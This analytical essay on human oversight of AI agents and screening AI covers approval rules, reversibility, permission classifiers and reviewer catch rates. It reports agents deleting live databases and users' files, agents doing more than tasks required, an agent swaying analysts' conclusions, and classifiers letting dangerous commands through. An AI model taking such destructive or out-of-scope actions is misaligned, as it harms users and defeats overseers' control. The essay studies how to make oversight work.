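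*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the final results after two years of follow-up, including interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds that the previous screening missed or could not yet detect.

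| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The trial's main aim was to show that AI-supported reading did not raise the rate of these cancers by more than 20%, and the results rule out an increase of more than 18%.

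The extra cancers may not come from the triage. The same radiologists also had the scores and the marks, so the trial can't separate the effect of deciding who reads an image from that of pointing out a suspicious spot. The trial also counted readings rather than hours, so if the remaining readings take longer, the time saved is less than 44%. The readers were mostly very experienced, and the trial used one AI product in one country's screening programme.

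The design couldn't have saved more than about half of the readings, because a radiologist still looked at every image. Full delegation would have saved all of them, so by this measure the design kept about 44% of the possible gain. The results of another trial might tempt a hospital to go further. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports that AI alone detected about 98% as many cancers as two radiologists in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which met the trial's standard for being no worse.

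However, screening also has to keep false alarms low. In MASAI, radiologists called back only 38.9% of the women whom the AI placed in its highest risk group, although their instructions were to call back everyone in that group except obvious false alarms. Hernström and colleagues credit this willingness to overrule the AI with keeping false alarms low. A hospital that called back every woman with a score of 10 would have recalled more than three times as many women as the radiologists did.

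### Whether this is still human oversight

In MASAI, AI sets how much human attention a case gets, but a person decides every case. Under READY's rule, people decide the 30% to 40% of cases where the agent's confidence is lowest and never see the rest. In auto mode, if the classifier blocks nothing, a session can run from the user's request to the finished work without a person seeing or making any of the decisions, which fits the definition of full delegation with an automatic brake.

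All three can reasonably be called human oversight. People decide what the AI should check for and what happens when it finds something. In auto mode, the user's words determine what counts as authorised, and a company can add rules, including ones that block an action even if a user asks for it. The user can still interrupt, and cases are sent to the user when the agent keeps trying to do something the classifier won't allow. Managers supervise their staff in much the same way, by setting rules and handling exceptions. A user who approves 97% of permission prompts may exercise less judgment than one who writes three sensible rules and reads the finished code.

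The case against this approach starts with the dangerous actions that the classifier wrongly allows. In the example of 10,000 actions, 1.7 dangerous ones run before any person has a chance to stop them. At launch, Anthropic said that in auto mode Claude "makes permission decisions on your behalf", which sounds more like replacing the overseer than helping one. If the agent and its checker come from the same company and share a blind spot, the checker is least likely to send a person the actions that most need review.

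The checker's miss rate is also hard to measure. Anthropic collected its 52 test cases from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it later. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed can't be in that set, so the real miss rate could be higher than 17%. Random sampling won't easily find them either. If 1.7 of the 9,952 allowed actions are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would need about 17,600 checks to have a 95% chance of finding one. At $4 each, that is about $70,000. A large company could afford this occasionally, but a small team would not generate enough actions to sample.

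However, people might not be better at the checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and the agents usually ignored it. The study estimates that an independent judge reading that evidence could have caught the problem in 74% of the runs, compared with 33% for human review.

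Those two percentages are weak evidence for preferring AI reviewers. Claude labelled the runs, so one AI system was judging how useful another would have been, and nobody reran the tasks to see whether either kind of review would have prevented the failure. The finding about ignored evidence is more useful because anyone can check it against the record. It suggests that a checker should look at what the agent overlooked. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a checker with the same information as the agent added little. Auto mode's classifier sees less than the agent does, which protects it from manipulation but also prevents it from detecting that the agent's next action contradicts a file the agent read earlier.

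Even if the 25% gain from auto mode is real, a restrained firm can have the extra output and remain restrained only if auto mode counts as human oversight. Otherwise, the 25% is part of what the firm gives up by keeping people in charge of individual actions. The question doesn't arise for high-stakes production changes if the firm follows Anthropic's advice, which is to have a person review them whether or not the classifier flags a problem.

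## Requiring approval only for irreversible actions

A firm can also decide in advance that certain kinds of action always need a person's approval, whether or not a model flags a problem. Firms usually choose irreversible actions, because a review is worth more when it prevents a larger loss. For example, when an agent is about to delete a contract, a review can save the contract if it is the only copy, but saves only the minute it would take to replace the file if there are others.

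### The value of waiting

An approval step also gives the firm time to learn more before it commits itself. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, showed that this time has a value of its own. For example, if a developer waits a year to build on wild land, people can learn more about what the land is worth before it is lost.

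Suppose an agent proposes deleting some old customer records that cost $100 a month to store. There is a 3% chance that a legal dispute will make them worth $5,000, and the firm's lawyers will know by next month. Over two months, the firm has three choices:

| Choice | Expected benefit |
|---|---|
| Delete now | $200 of storage saved |
| Keep for both months | 0.03 × $5,000 = $150 |
| Wait a month, then decide | 0.03 × $5,000 + 0.97 × $100 = $247 |

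Waiting is $47 better than deleting the records now, even though the firm gives up $100 of savings in the first month. A manager who considers only the first two rows will delete the records. Waiting would still be worthwhile if that month's storage cost up to $147.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, define the option value as the gain from being able to learn before choosing, provided that one doesn't act now:

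option value = E[max(keep, delete)] − max(E[keep], E[delete])

E is the average over the possible outcomes. The first term is what the firm gets if it chooses after hearing from the lawyers ($247), and the second is what it gets if it chooses without hearing from them ($150). The option value is the difference, $97, which outweighs the $50 advantage of deleting now over keeping the records for good. The option value cannot be negative, because a firm can always ignore what it learns.

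Option value can be large even when acting looks much better on average. Fisher and Hanemann give a partly hypothetical example of a Mexican mountain habitat where a wild relative of corn grows. The expected future benefits are $3.1 billion from developing the land and $0.76 billion from preserving it, but the option value is $328 million.

However, the OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if it can't reduce the uncertainty. An approver who knows no more than the agent and looks nothing up therefore adds no option value. Delay can also do irreversible harm itself, as it may with climate change. Fisher and Hanemann assume that people can learn without acting, which isn't always true. For example, a firm that wants to know which of two emails customers will answer has to send some.

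Some irreversible actions also matter too little to justify a review. *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026), an article by the design firm AI Guild Blue, recommends live approval only for actions that are both irreversible and high-stakes, and fixed rules for trivial ones. Nobody can unsend a routine delivery confirmation, for example, but a person who has to approve hundreds of them will probably stop reading them.

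### How often agents do something irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public interface. A tool call is a single action, such as reading a file or sending an email. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

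Anthropic's model, Claude, made these classifications because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the data themselves. Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound. Even rare mistakes could more than double the 0.8% figure. If 1% of the calls that Claude classified as reversible were irreversible, the true share would be 1.8%.

Software engineering also accounted for nearly half of the calls. Programmers usually keep old versions of their files, so an agent's edits are easy to reverse. An agent that issues refunds or writes to customers probably takes irreversible actions much more often.

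Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, got a much higher figure when they applied an approval rule to 8,761 recorded tool calls from ordinary benchmark tasks. The rule would have stopped the agent on 1,904 of those calls, or about 22%. Besides irreversible actions, it covers actions that are hard to reverse and actions that someone can make up for at a known cost. How often an agent has to stop for approval depends heavily on the kind of work and on how broad the firm's rule is.

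The share of work that needs approval also depends on whether the firm counts actions or tasks. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible and they occur independently, a task with 100 actions has a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action. That is why Dayos can have people handle or approve 40% of its tickets even if very few of its agent's actions are irreversible.

Anthropic also studied how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share rose to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work the agent does before it stops or someone stops it), compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

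Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in, and advises against rules that require approval of every action. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Either way, interrupting works well for reversible actions, but it is too late once an email has gone out.

### What the approvals cost

If t is the AI's time per step, q is the share of steps that need approval and h is the time until a person answers, then

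relative speed = t / (t + q × h)

With Anthropic's 0.8% as q, the results are:

| AI time per step | Time until a person answers | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5 minutes | 96% |
| 1 second | 5 minutes | 29% |
| 1 minute | 4 hours | 34% |
| 1 second | 4 hours | 0.9% |

In a run of 1,000 steps, eight need approval. At five minutes each, the approvals take 40 minutes. If the AI takes one minute per step, this adds little to its 1,000 minutes of work. If it takes one second per step, its work takes only 17 minutes, and the approvals take more than twice as long. To keep 90% of its rival's speed with one-second steps, the firm would have to reduce approvals to about one step in 2,700 or have people answer within 14 seconds.

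The firm keeps a much larger share of the hours saved. If each step takes ten minutes by hand, the eight five-minute approvals use up less than 1% of the hours saved at either AI speed. If each approval takes four hours to be answered, they use up about a fifth.

These figures also depend on the 0.8% escalation rate. If steps take one minute and answers take five, the 22% rate that Waghmare and Sufi found would reduce the relative speed from 96% to 48%.

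A firm can recover much of the lost time by saving the irreversible steps for the end. With one-minute steps, eight four-hour waits add 32 hours to a run of about 17 hours. If the agent can finish everything else and then ask for all eight approvals together, it waits only four hours, and relative speed rises from 34% to 81%. This isn't possible when later steps depend on the outcome of an irreversible one, such as a supplier's answer to an email.

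*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works this way. The agent edits a private copy of the files, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. When the task is done, the system checks the edits and messages together, then releases or discards them all. In tests on 45 risky tasks, average time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when the approver said yes to everything, a relative speed of 81%.

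That included only about 12 seconds of waiting per approval. If a person took five minutes, relative speed would fall to about 8%, because the tasks are so short. The system undid mistakes in a median of four milliseconds, but it could not make approvals faster.

### Making more actions reversible

*Revisable by Design* (2026) treats the share of irreversible actions as a property of the task and its tools. If that is right, a firm can reduce the number of approvals by changing the tools.

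Railway, a software hosting company, made such a change after an accident in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes how a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which provides software that car rental businesses rely on. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Someone who deleted the data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used a programming interface that deleted data immediately. Railway recovered the data from a separate backup and added the 48-hour delay to that interface too.

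Backups take up storage, and restoring one loses any work done since it was made. Railway's *Backups* describes daily copies that the company keeps for six days. A customer who relies on these loses half a day's work on average, and can't recover from a mistake that nobody notices for a week. Railway also offers recovery to any moment, which requires storing a continuous record of changes.

Restoring an agent to an earlier saved state can make it repeat an action. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which restored agents made the same payment twice. Backups also have to be kept where the agent can't delete them. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that a law professor who had asked Claude to renumber some pages lost a year of lecture notes and recovered them only because Dropbox kept old versions that Claude couldn't delete.

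Delayed settlement works for payments much as Railway's 48-hour window does for data. The agent orders a payment and carries on with other work while the firm holds the money for a day, during which anyone responsible can cancel the payment. At 5% interest, holding $10,000 for a day costs about $1.40, but the delay may cost the firm much more if a supplier won't ship until the money arrives. The delay protects the firm only if someone checks the payment in time. If everyone is on holiday, a delayed payment goes out anyway, whereas one that needs approval does not.

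In a staged release, a firm gives a new version of its software to perhaps 1% of customers before everyone else. If that group finds a serious fault, the other 99% never see it. But the firm has to run two versions at once and wait at each stage, while a rival can release to everyone on the first day. Rare faults may also get through. A trial with 10,000 customers has only about a 10% chance of revealing a fault that affects one customer in 100,000.

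Spending limits cap how much an agent can lose before anyone notices, though they don't bring the money back. Waghmare and Sufi suggest a pre-approved budget for actions that someone can make up for at a known cost. With a limit of $500 a day, a faulty agent can lose $3,500 in a week, and fifty agents with the same fault can lose $175,000, so the firm also needs a limit on the total. Sensible purchases above the limit have to wait, however.

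In a test environment, the agent can break things without affecting customers. Prisma, a company that makes database tools, tells agents to create a temporary database for each task and never to delete data anywhere else unless a person confirms it. A firm that uses a test environment has to build it, keep it similar to the real system, and make sure the two are separate. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes an agent that destroyed a live database because it mistook it for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data. In another case, described by Cross, a user told Claude Code to change only a test copy, but it deleted about 48,000 real files because a link in Windows connected the copy to the originals. Giving the agent no permission to change the live system is safer than telling it to stay away.

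None of these methods can undo the effect of an email that a customer has already read. *Parallax* (2026) therefore recommends saving a copy before every destructive action inside the firm's own systems, and requiring human approval for irreversible actions outside them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to undo agents' mistakes, and even fewer dealt with effects outside the agent's own system.

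### Reversible steps with irreversible results

A rule that checks one action at a time can miss harm that builds up gradually. Suppose an agent reduces a firm's orders from its backup supplier by a little each month. No reduction would need approval, because the firm could reverse any one of them the next day. But after two years the supplier may have closed the production line.

Undoing many steps is also less reliable than undoing one. If a firm has a 99% chance of undoing each of 100 steps, and the outcomes are independent, it has a 37% chance of undoing them all.

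The best reply is to check the combined effect of actions as well as each individual step. *POLAR* (2026) calculates the cumulative loss over a sequence of actions. Chen and colleagues' system, Cordon, looks for risky combinations, such as an agent reading a log that contains a secret key, summarising it, and posting the summary to a chat channel. Each step seems reasonable alone. In a test of 45 risky tasks, controls modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, while Cordon stopped all 45. Chen and colleagues built those tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon looks for, so it would probably do less well on other tasks.

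Checking combinations may require few extra approvals. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that factors in what the agent has already read. In recorded attacks, it would have stopped all 29 harmful actions they could identify, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that requires approval for any change. It needed only nine more approvals across 1,209 harmless runs. It stopped the 11 additional actions because it treated web page visits as a possible way to leak data, so its advantage may not extend to other kinds of harm.

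These systems check one task or session at a time, so they wouldn't detect a supplier disappearing over two years. To catch this, the firm could require approval whenever orders from any supplier have fallen 20% since a person last approved a change. This might add only a few decisions a year, but someone has to think of the right quantities to watch.

### When the undo button doesn't work

Whether an action is reversible often depends on the circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made another edit as a colleague might, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This removed the agent's mistake but also erased the colleague's work in all eight tests. A more careful method kept both people's good work when the edits were in different paragraphs. When the edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. After a browser tab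 was closed, Chromium (Chrome's open-source relative) and Firefox could recover unsaved text from a simple text box, but Safari couldn't.

Railway's delayed deletion has similar gaps. In a help-forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data inside a database asked for the kind of data recovery PocketOS had received. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios", because PocketOS had lost the whole storage volume.

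A firm can deal with this by treating an action as reversible only after it has saved the previous state, confirmed it has permission to restore it, and made sure no outsider will see the change before it is undone. In Waghmare and Sufi's system, if saving fails, the action needs approval. This makes the escalation rate less predictable, since a broken backup could suddenly send every file edit to a person.

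Someone also has to label how reversible each action is, and people may disagree. Sufi reviewed 148 tools that the researchers had labelled with AI assistance, and agreed with only 75 of the labels. In 67 of the other 73 cases, he chose a less reversible category. He accepted most of his ratings in batches from an AI's suggestions, so we can't use his review to determine which labels were right. But agreement on about half the labels is low when the approval rule depends on them.

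The two kinds of labelling error have very different consequences, so a firm can require approval whenever it is unsure whether a step is reversible. If it wrongly requires approval for 1% of its reversible steps, relative speed falls from 96% to 92% when steps take one minute and answers take five. If it instead overlooks one irreversible step in ten, 800 of every million steps will be irreversible and run without approval. To check for such errors, the firm can pick 299 actions labelled reversible at random and try to undo them on a copy of its systems. If it can undo them all, it can be 95% confident that at least 99% of the actions with that label are reversible.

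### Becoming dependent on AI

The decision to use AI may itself become hard to reverse. A firm that hands its invoices to agents can take the work back a week later. After five years, the people who knew how to do it may have left, and the firm may have agreed to prices it can't afford without automation. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process at the scale of a whole society. The remaining staff may also be less able to supervise the agents. AI Guild Blue relays an argument by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi that long use of AI can erode the mental abilities that oversight depends on.

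No approval step would catch this, because becoming dependent isn't an action that an agent takes. The firm can still treat giving up its last alternative as irreversible and require board approval for it. It can also keep people in practice. Working without agents one day a month takes nearly 5% of a team's time, which costs about $50,000 a year if its payroll is $1 million. This would be worthwhile if there were a 2% chance each year of having to manage without the agents, and practice would reduce the loss by at least $2.5 million.

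Practice becomes less useful as the agents do more. If the agents process a thousand times as many invoices as the staff could, training won't let the staff take over the whole job. The firm may still be able to keep enough skill to judge the agents' work and run a smaller service while it finds a replacement.

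## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

An engineer already at the screen can approve an agent's request in two seconds without reading it, or in two minutes after reading it. On a six-minute task, relative speed is 99% if the engineer approves without reading and 75% if the engineer reads first. A fair comparison of speeds holds the share of errors caught constant, because otherwise a firm will conclude that its least careful engineers provide the most efficient oversight.

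A sign-off can cause a long delay even when the engineer doesn't read the request. If the engineer takes 28 minutes to notice it, skipping the two minutes of reading shortens the delay by only 7% and gives up most of the protection.

Many firms probably rely on human reviewers without ever having measured what share of errors those reviewers catch. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

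### One dangerous command each

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that measured how often people reject dangerous commands shown in permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers did coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session one prompt's text was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

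They refused the command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. If the people's mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the people would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed. They refused six, which suggests that the commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to recognise.

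Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but some of the drop could come from which testers reach 50 prompts, since those who approve everything immediately may get there sooner.

The setting was artificial. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and developers who do might read more carefully. But people may be more alert than usual when they know they are being evaluated, and "clearly dangerous" commands should be easier to spot than most real mistakes. The classifier did a little worse on Anthropic's 52 real cases of agents overstepping their instructions, where it missed 17%. The published results also don't include how often the testers refused harmless commands, which matters because a reviewer could catch every dangerous command by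 refusing everything.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the experiment in the article announcing auto mode as the default. Willison (2026), a software developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads, and would rather run agents without access to anything they could badly damage.

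Records of ordinary use are consistent with the experiment but are weaker evidence. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts, and the figure was 97% in August. If only one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%, so a high approval rate could reflect good judgment. Good judgment is a less plausible explanation for the users' settings. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users have at some point either turned them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

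Users may also have little information about the actions they approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had allowed every action in advance, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

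### A weak reviewer in the escalation rule

By the escalation rule, a $4 review was barely worthwhile in the earlier payment example, where each payment had a 0.1% chance of losing $10,000 and reviewers stopped half of the wrong ones. If they caught errors only as often as Anthropic's testers did, the decision would change:

| Catch rate | Expected benefit of a $4 review | Lowest chance of error that justifies it |
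|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.00 | 0.08% |
| 17% | $1.70 | 0.24% |
| 13.6% | $1.36 | 0.29% |
| 5% | $0.50 | 0.80% |

Reviewing 10,000 of these payments would cost $40,000 and avoid $13,600 of losses. The firm should either stop reviewing them or find better reviewers. Checking payments is a different job from approving commands, so a real firm would need its own figure.

However, careless reviewers usually spend less than $4 worth of time, which is four minutes at $60 an hour. A five-second click costs about eight cents. If the click stops 13.6% of wrong payments and nobody has to wait for it, its net benefit is $1.28 per payment, compared with $1 for the careful review. On 10,000 payments, clicking saves the firm about $39,000 of reviewers' time but adds about $36,000 in losses from wrong payments. If the firm bears those losses itself, it gains only about $3,000. If its customers bear them,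 the firm has a strong incentive to keep a sign-off that stops few wrong payments.

### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and overlook evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) distinguishes errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no warning, from errors of commission, in which they follow its wrong advice.

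*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
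|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could rate mammograms, so lack of skill can't explain most of the drop. But the AI product was fictitious, and few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong 30% of the time.

Real errors are usually much rarer, which makes them harder to catch. If one request in a thousand is bad, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time. A reviewer who reads every request carefully usually sees the same result but gets through fewer requests. Neither reviewer learns which habit is better until something goes badly wrong.

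People seem to catch a larger share of bad actions when those actions are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people with no software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven, taking about eight seconds per decision. The frequency of bad actions may be one reason they did so much better than Anthropic's testers. Another may be that they saw plain descriptions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, instead of commands. Participants may also have been right to approve some of the seven, since a user could be glad that the assistant called the airport without being asked.

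Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied errors that a reviewer has to go looking for. They gave 36 people who could program in Python six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of these 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so asking reviewers whether they were sure would have revealed little. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used agents did no better than people who rarely did.

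A visible failure seems to have made participants more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects immediately after a task in which the agent's code had failed the checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and over the whole session the share of defects fixed did not differ before and after a visible failure.

### Oversight that makes a bad system acceptable

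Green reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He sorts them into three approaches and argues that none is likely to work:

| What the policy requires | Green's objection |
|---|---|
| No decision may be "solely" automated | Any token human involvement satisfies the rule |
| An official must be free to overrule the algorithm | People often overrule good advice and follow bad advice |
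| Human input must be "meaningful" | No policy defines this, and the usual suggestions, such as explaining the algorithm, don't reliably help |

He cites police in London, who judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In several parts of the United States, judges often rejected an algorithm's advice to release defendants, which increased the number in jail.

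Green's larger worry is that ineffective oversight is itself harmful. A government may decide that a system is too unreliable to use alone, then adopt it anyway because an official will sign each decision. If the official can't detect the errors, the signature removes the objection to the system without making it more reliable. It also shifts blame to the official. A welfare officer with two minutes per case becomes responsible for a wrongly stopped benefit, although senior managers chose the algorithm and set the time limit.

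Green doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone. He wants an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly define effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They add that overseers need time, resources and clear responsibilities, and that making people responsible without giving them the power to prevent harm creates an illusion of control.

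Not all the evidence supports Green. He acknowledges that staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Pennsylvania overrode many of its errors. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also argues that research on oversight consists largely of theory and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, so the failure rates may not match those in real workplaces. And approving a system in advance can't stop an individual wrong decision later, so something still has to check the cases. Even so, gathering the evidence Green demands is a small burden compared with the harm of relying on a check that fails. A firm that counts human approval as a safeguard should be able to say how many bad requests its approvers stop.

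### Adding a person to a better machine

Approval steps rest on the assumption that a person and an AI together will do better than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Differences were measured in Hedges' g, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse, by 0.23, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

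The result depended strongly on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The combination gained 0.46 when the person was better and lost 0.54 when the AI was. In one set of experiments, people alone identified 81% of birds correctly and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right and the AI 73%, and together they got 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. In over 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in an approval step.

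Most of those experiments predate today's AI systems. An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier experiments. It shows the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures could be wrong. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone.

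We can learn little about rare disasters from these averages. A reviewer who slightly lowers the accuracy of 10,000 routine decisions could still be valuable by preventing a single disastrous one. But the averages are evidence against sending every decision to a person once the AI makes those decisions better than people do. Combinations of people and AI did better when the two divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. The researchers call that analysis exploratory, since studies that divide the work may differ in other ways.

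### Fewer and larger decisions

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that they think harder about plans. These rates don't measure the share of errors users catch, because a plan offers more to disagree with than a single command, and some rejections will be matters of taste. A plan also contains more information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the most common approval prompts show a bare command on one line, the least informative format in wide use.

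Suppose a task needs either twenty prompts that take ten seconds each or one plan that takes five minutes to read. The plan takes 100 seconds more of the user's time. But if the user takes five minutes to notice each request, the plan cuts waiting from 100 minutes to five. Fewer, larger decisions can therefore raise wage costs slightly while finishing the task much sooner.

Firms can also reduce the number of prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated space that keeps it from affecting anything outside. Anthropic reported that this reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%. Someone has to set up the sandbox, and if they make a mistake, the agent could affect things outside it without a prompt.

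Showing people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In a second version of Yan's experiment, a model approved eight harmless actions and left ten for the user, including all seven excessive ones. The user's total time fell from 142 seconds to 120, but users blocked 53.9% of the seven, no better than when they had to approve everything. In a third version, users wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that came back to them. Altogether they blocked only 40% of the excessive actions. Some participants joined that group after random assignment had ended, but the result suggests that people who set their own rules may not enforce them.

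An agent can also go beyond a plan after the user approves it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the task required. The practitioners also admitted clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when short of time.

Another weakness of large decisions is that the agent may already have shaped them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts a coding agent and data from a fictional farming cooperative, and asked them to decide whether the cooperative should expand or end an advice programme. The analysis involved four choices of method, each with two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which option the agent would honestly argue for. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards,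 77% repeated its arguments in their own explanations, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

Following the agent wasn't an error here, since both answers were reasonable. But if the agent had leaned the same way for a bad reason, the analysts' approval would have been little protection. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This probably matters little, given the size of the effect.

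Removing the agent could easily make things worse. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, 6% of analyses done with the agent had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it, and the median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. The researchers suggest having the agent ask for the person's view first or present the best case for both options. If that took five minutes for each of the four choices, the work would take 85 minutes, and the analyst would keep only a fifth of the time saved. Asking only about the most important choice would preserve four-fifths.

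### Planted errors and time to read

A firm can measure how attentive its reviewers are by planting bad requests among the real ones, as Anthropic's experiment did. A planted request must have no effect if a reviewer approves it. With about 100 planted errors, a firm can estimate a catch rate near 50% to within ten percentage points. If one request in fifty is planted and a reviewer handles ten requests an hour, a single reviewer would take about 500 hours to see 100 planted errors.

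Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. In the payment example, adding 200 planted requests to 10,000 real ones raises the share of bad requests from 0.1% to about 2%. The extra reviews cost $800, not counting the work of inventing the planted requests. Since wrong payments put $100,000 at risk, planting recovers that $800 if it raises the catch rate by 0.8 percentage points. The extra work can also lengthen delays by much more than 2%. If a reviewer can handle ten requests an hour and already receives nine, 2% more requests would raise the average time per request, including waiting, from an hour to about 73 minutes.

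The evidence that planting errors improves reviewers' attention is indirect. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. Practice may explain part of the increase. The short-lived improvement after a visible failure suggests that a yearly exercise would do little, and that reviewers need regular planted errors and prompt feedback.

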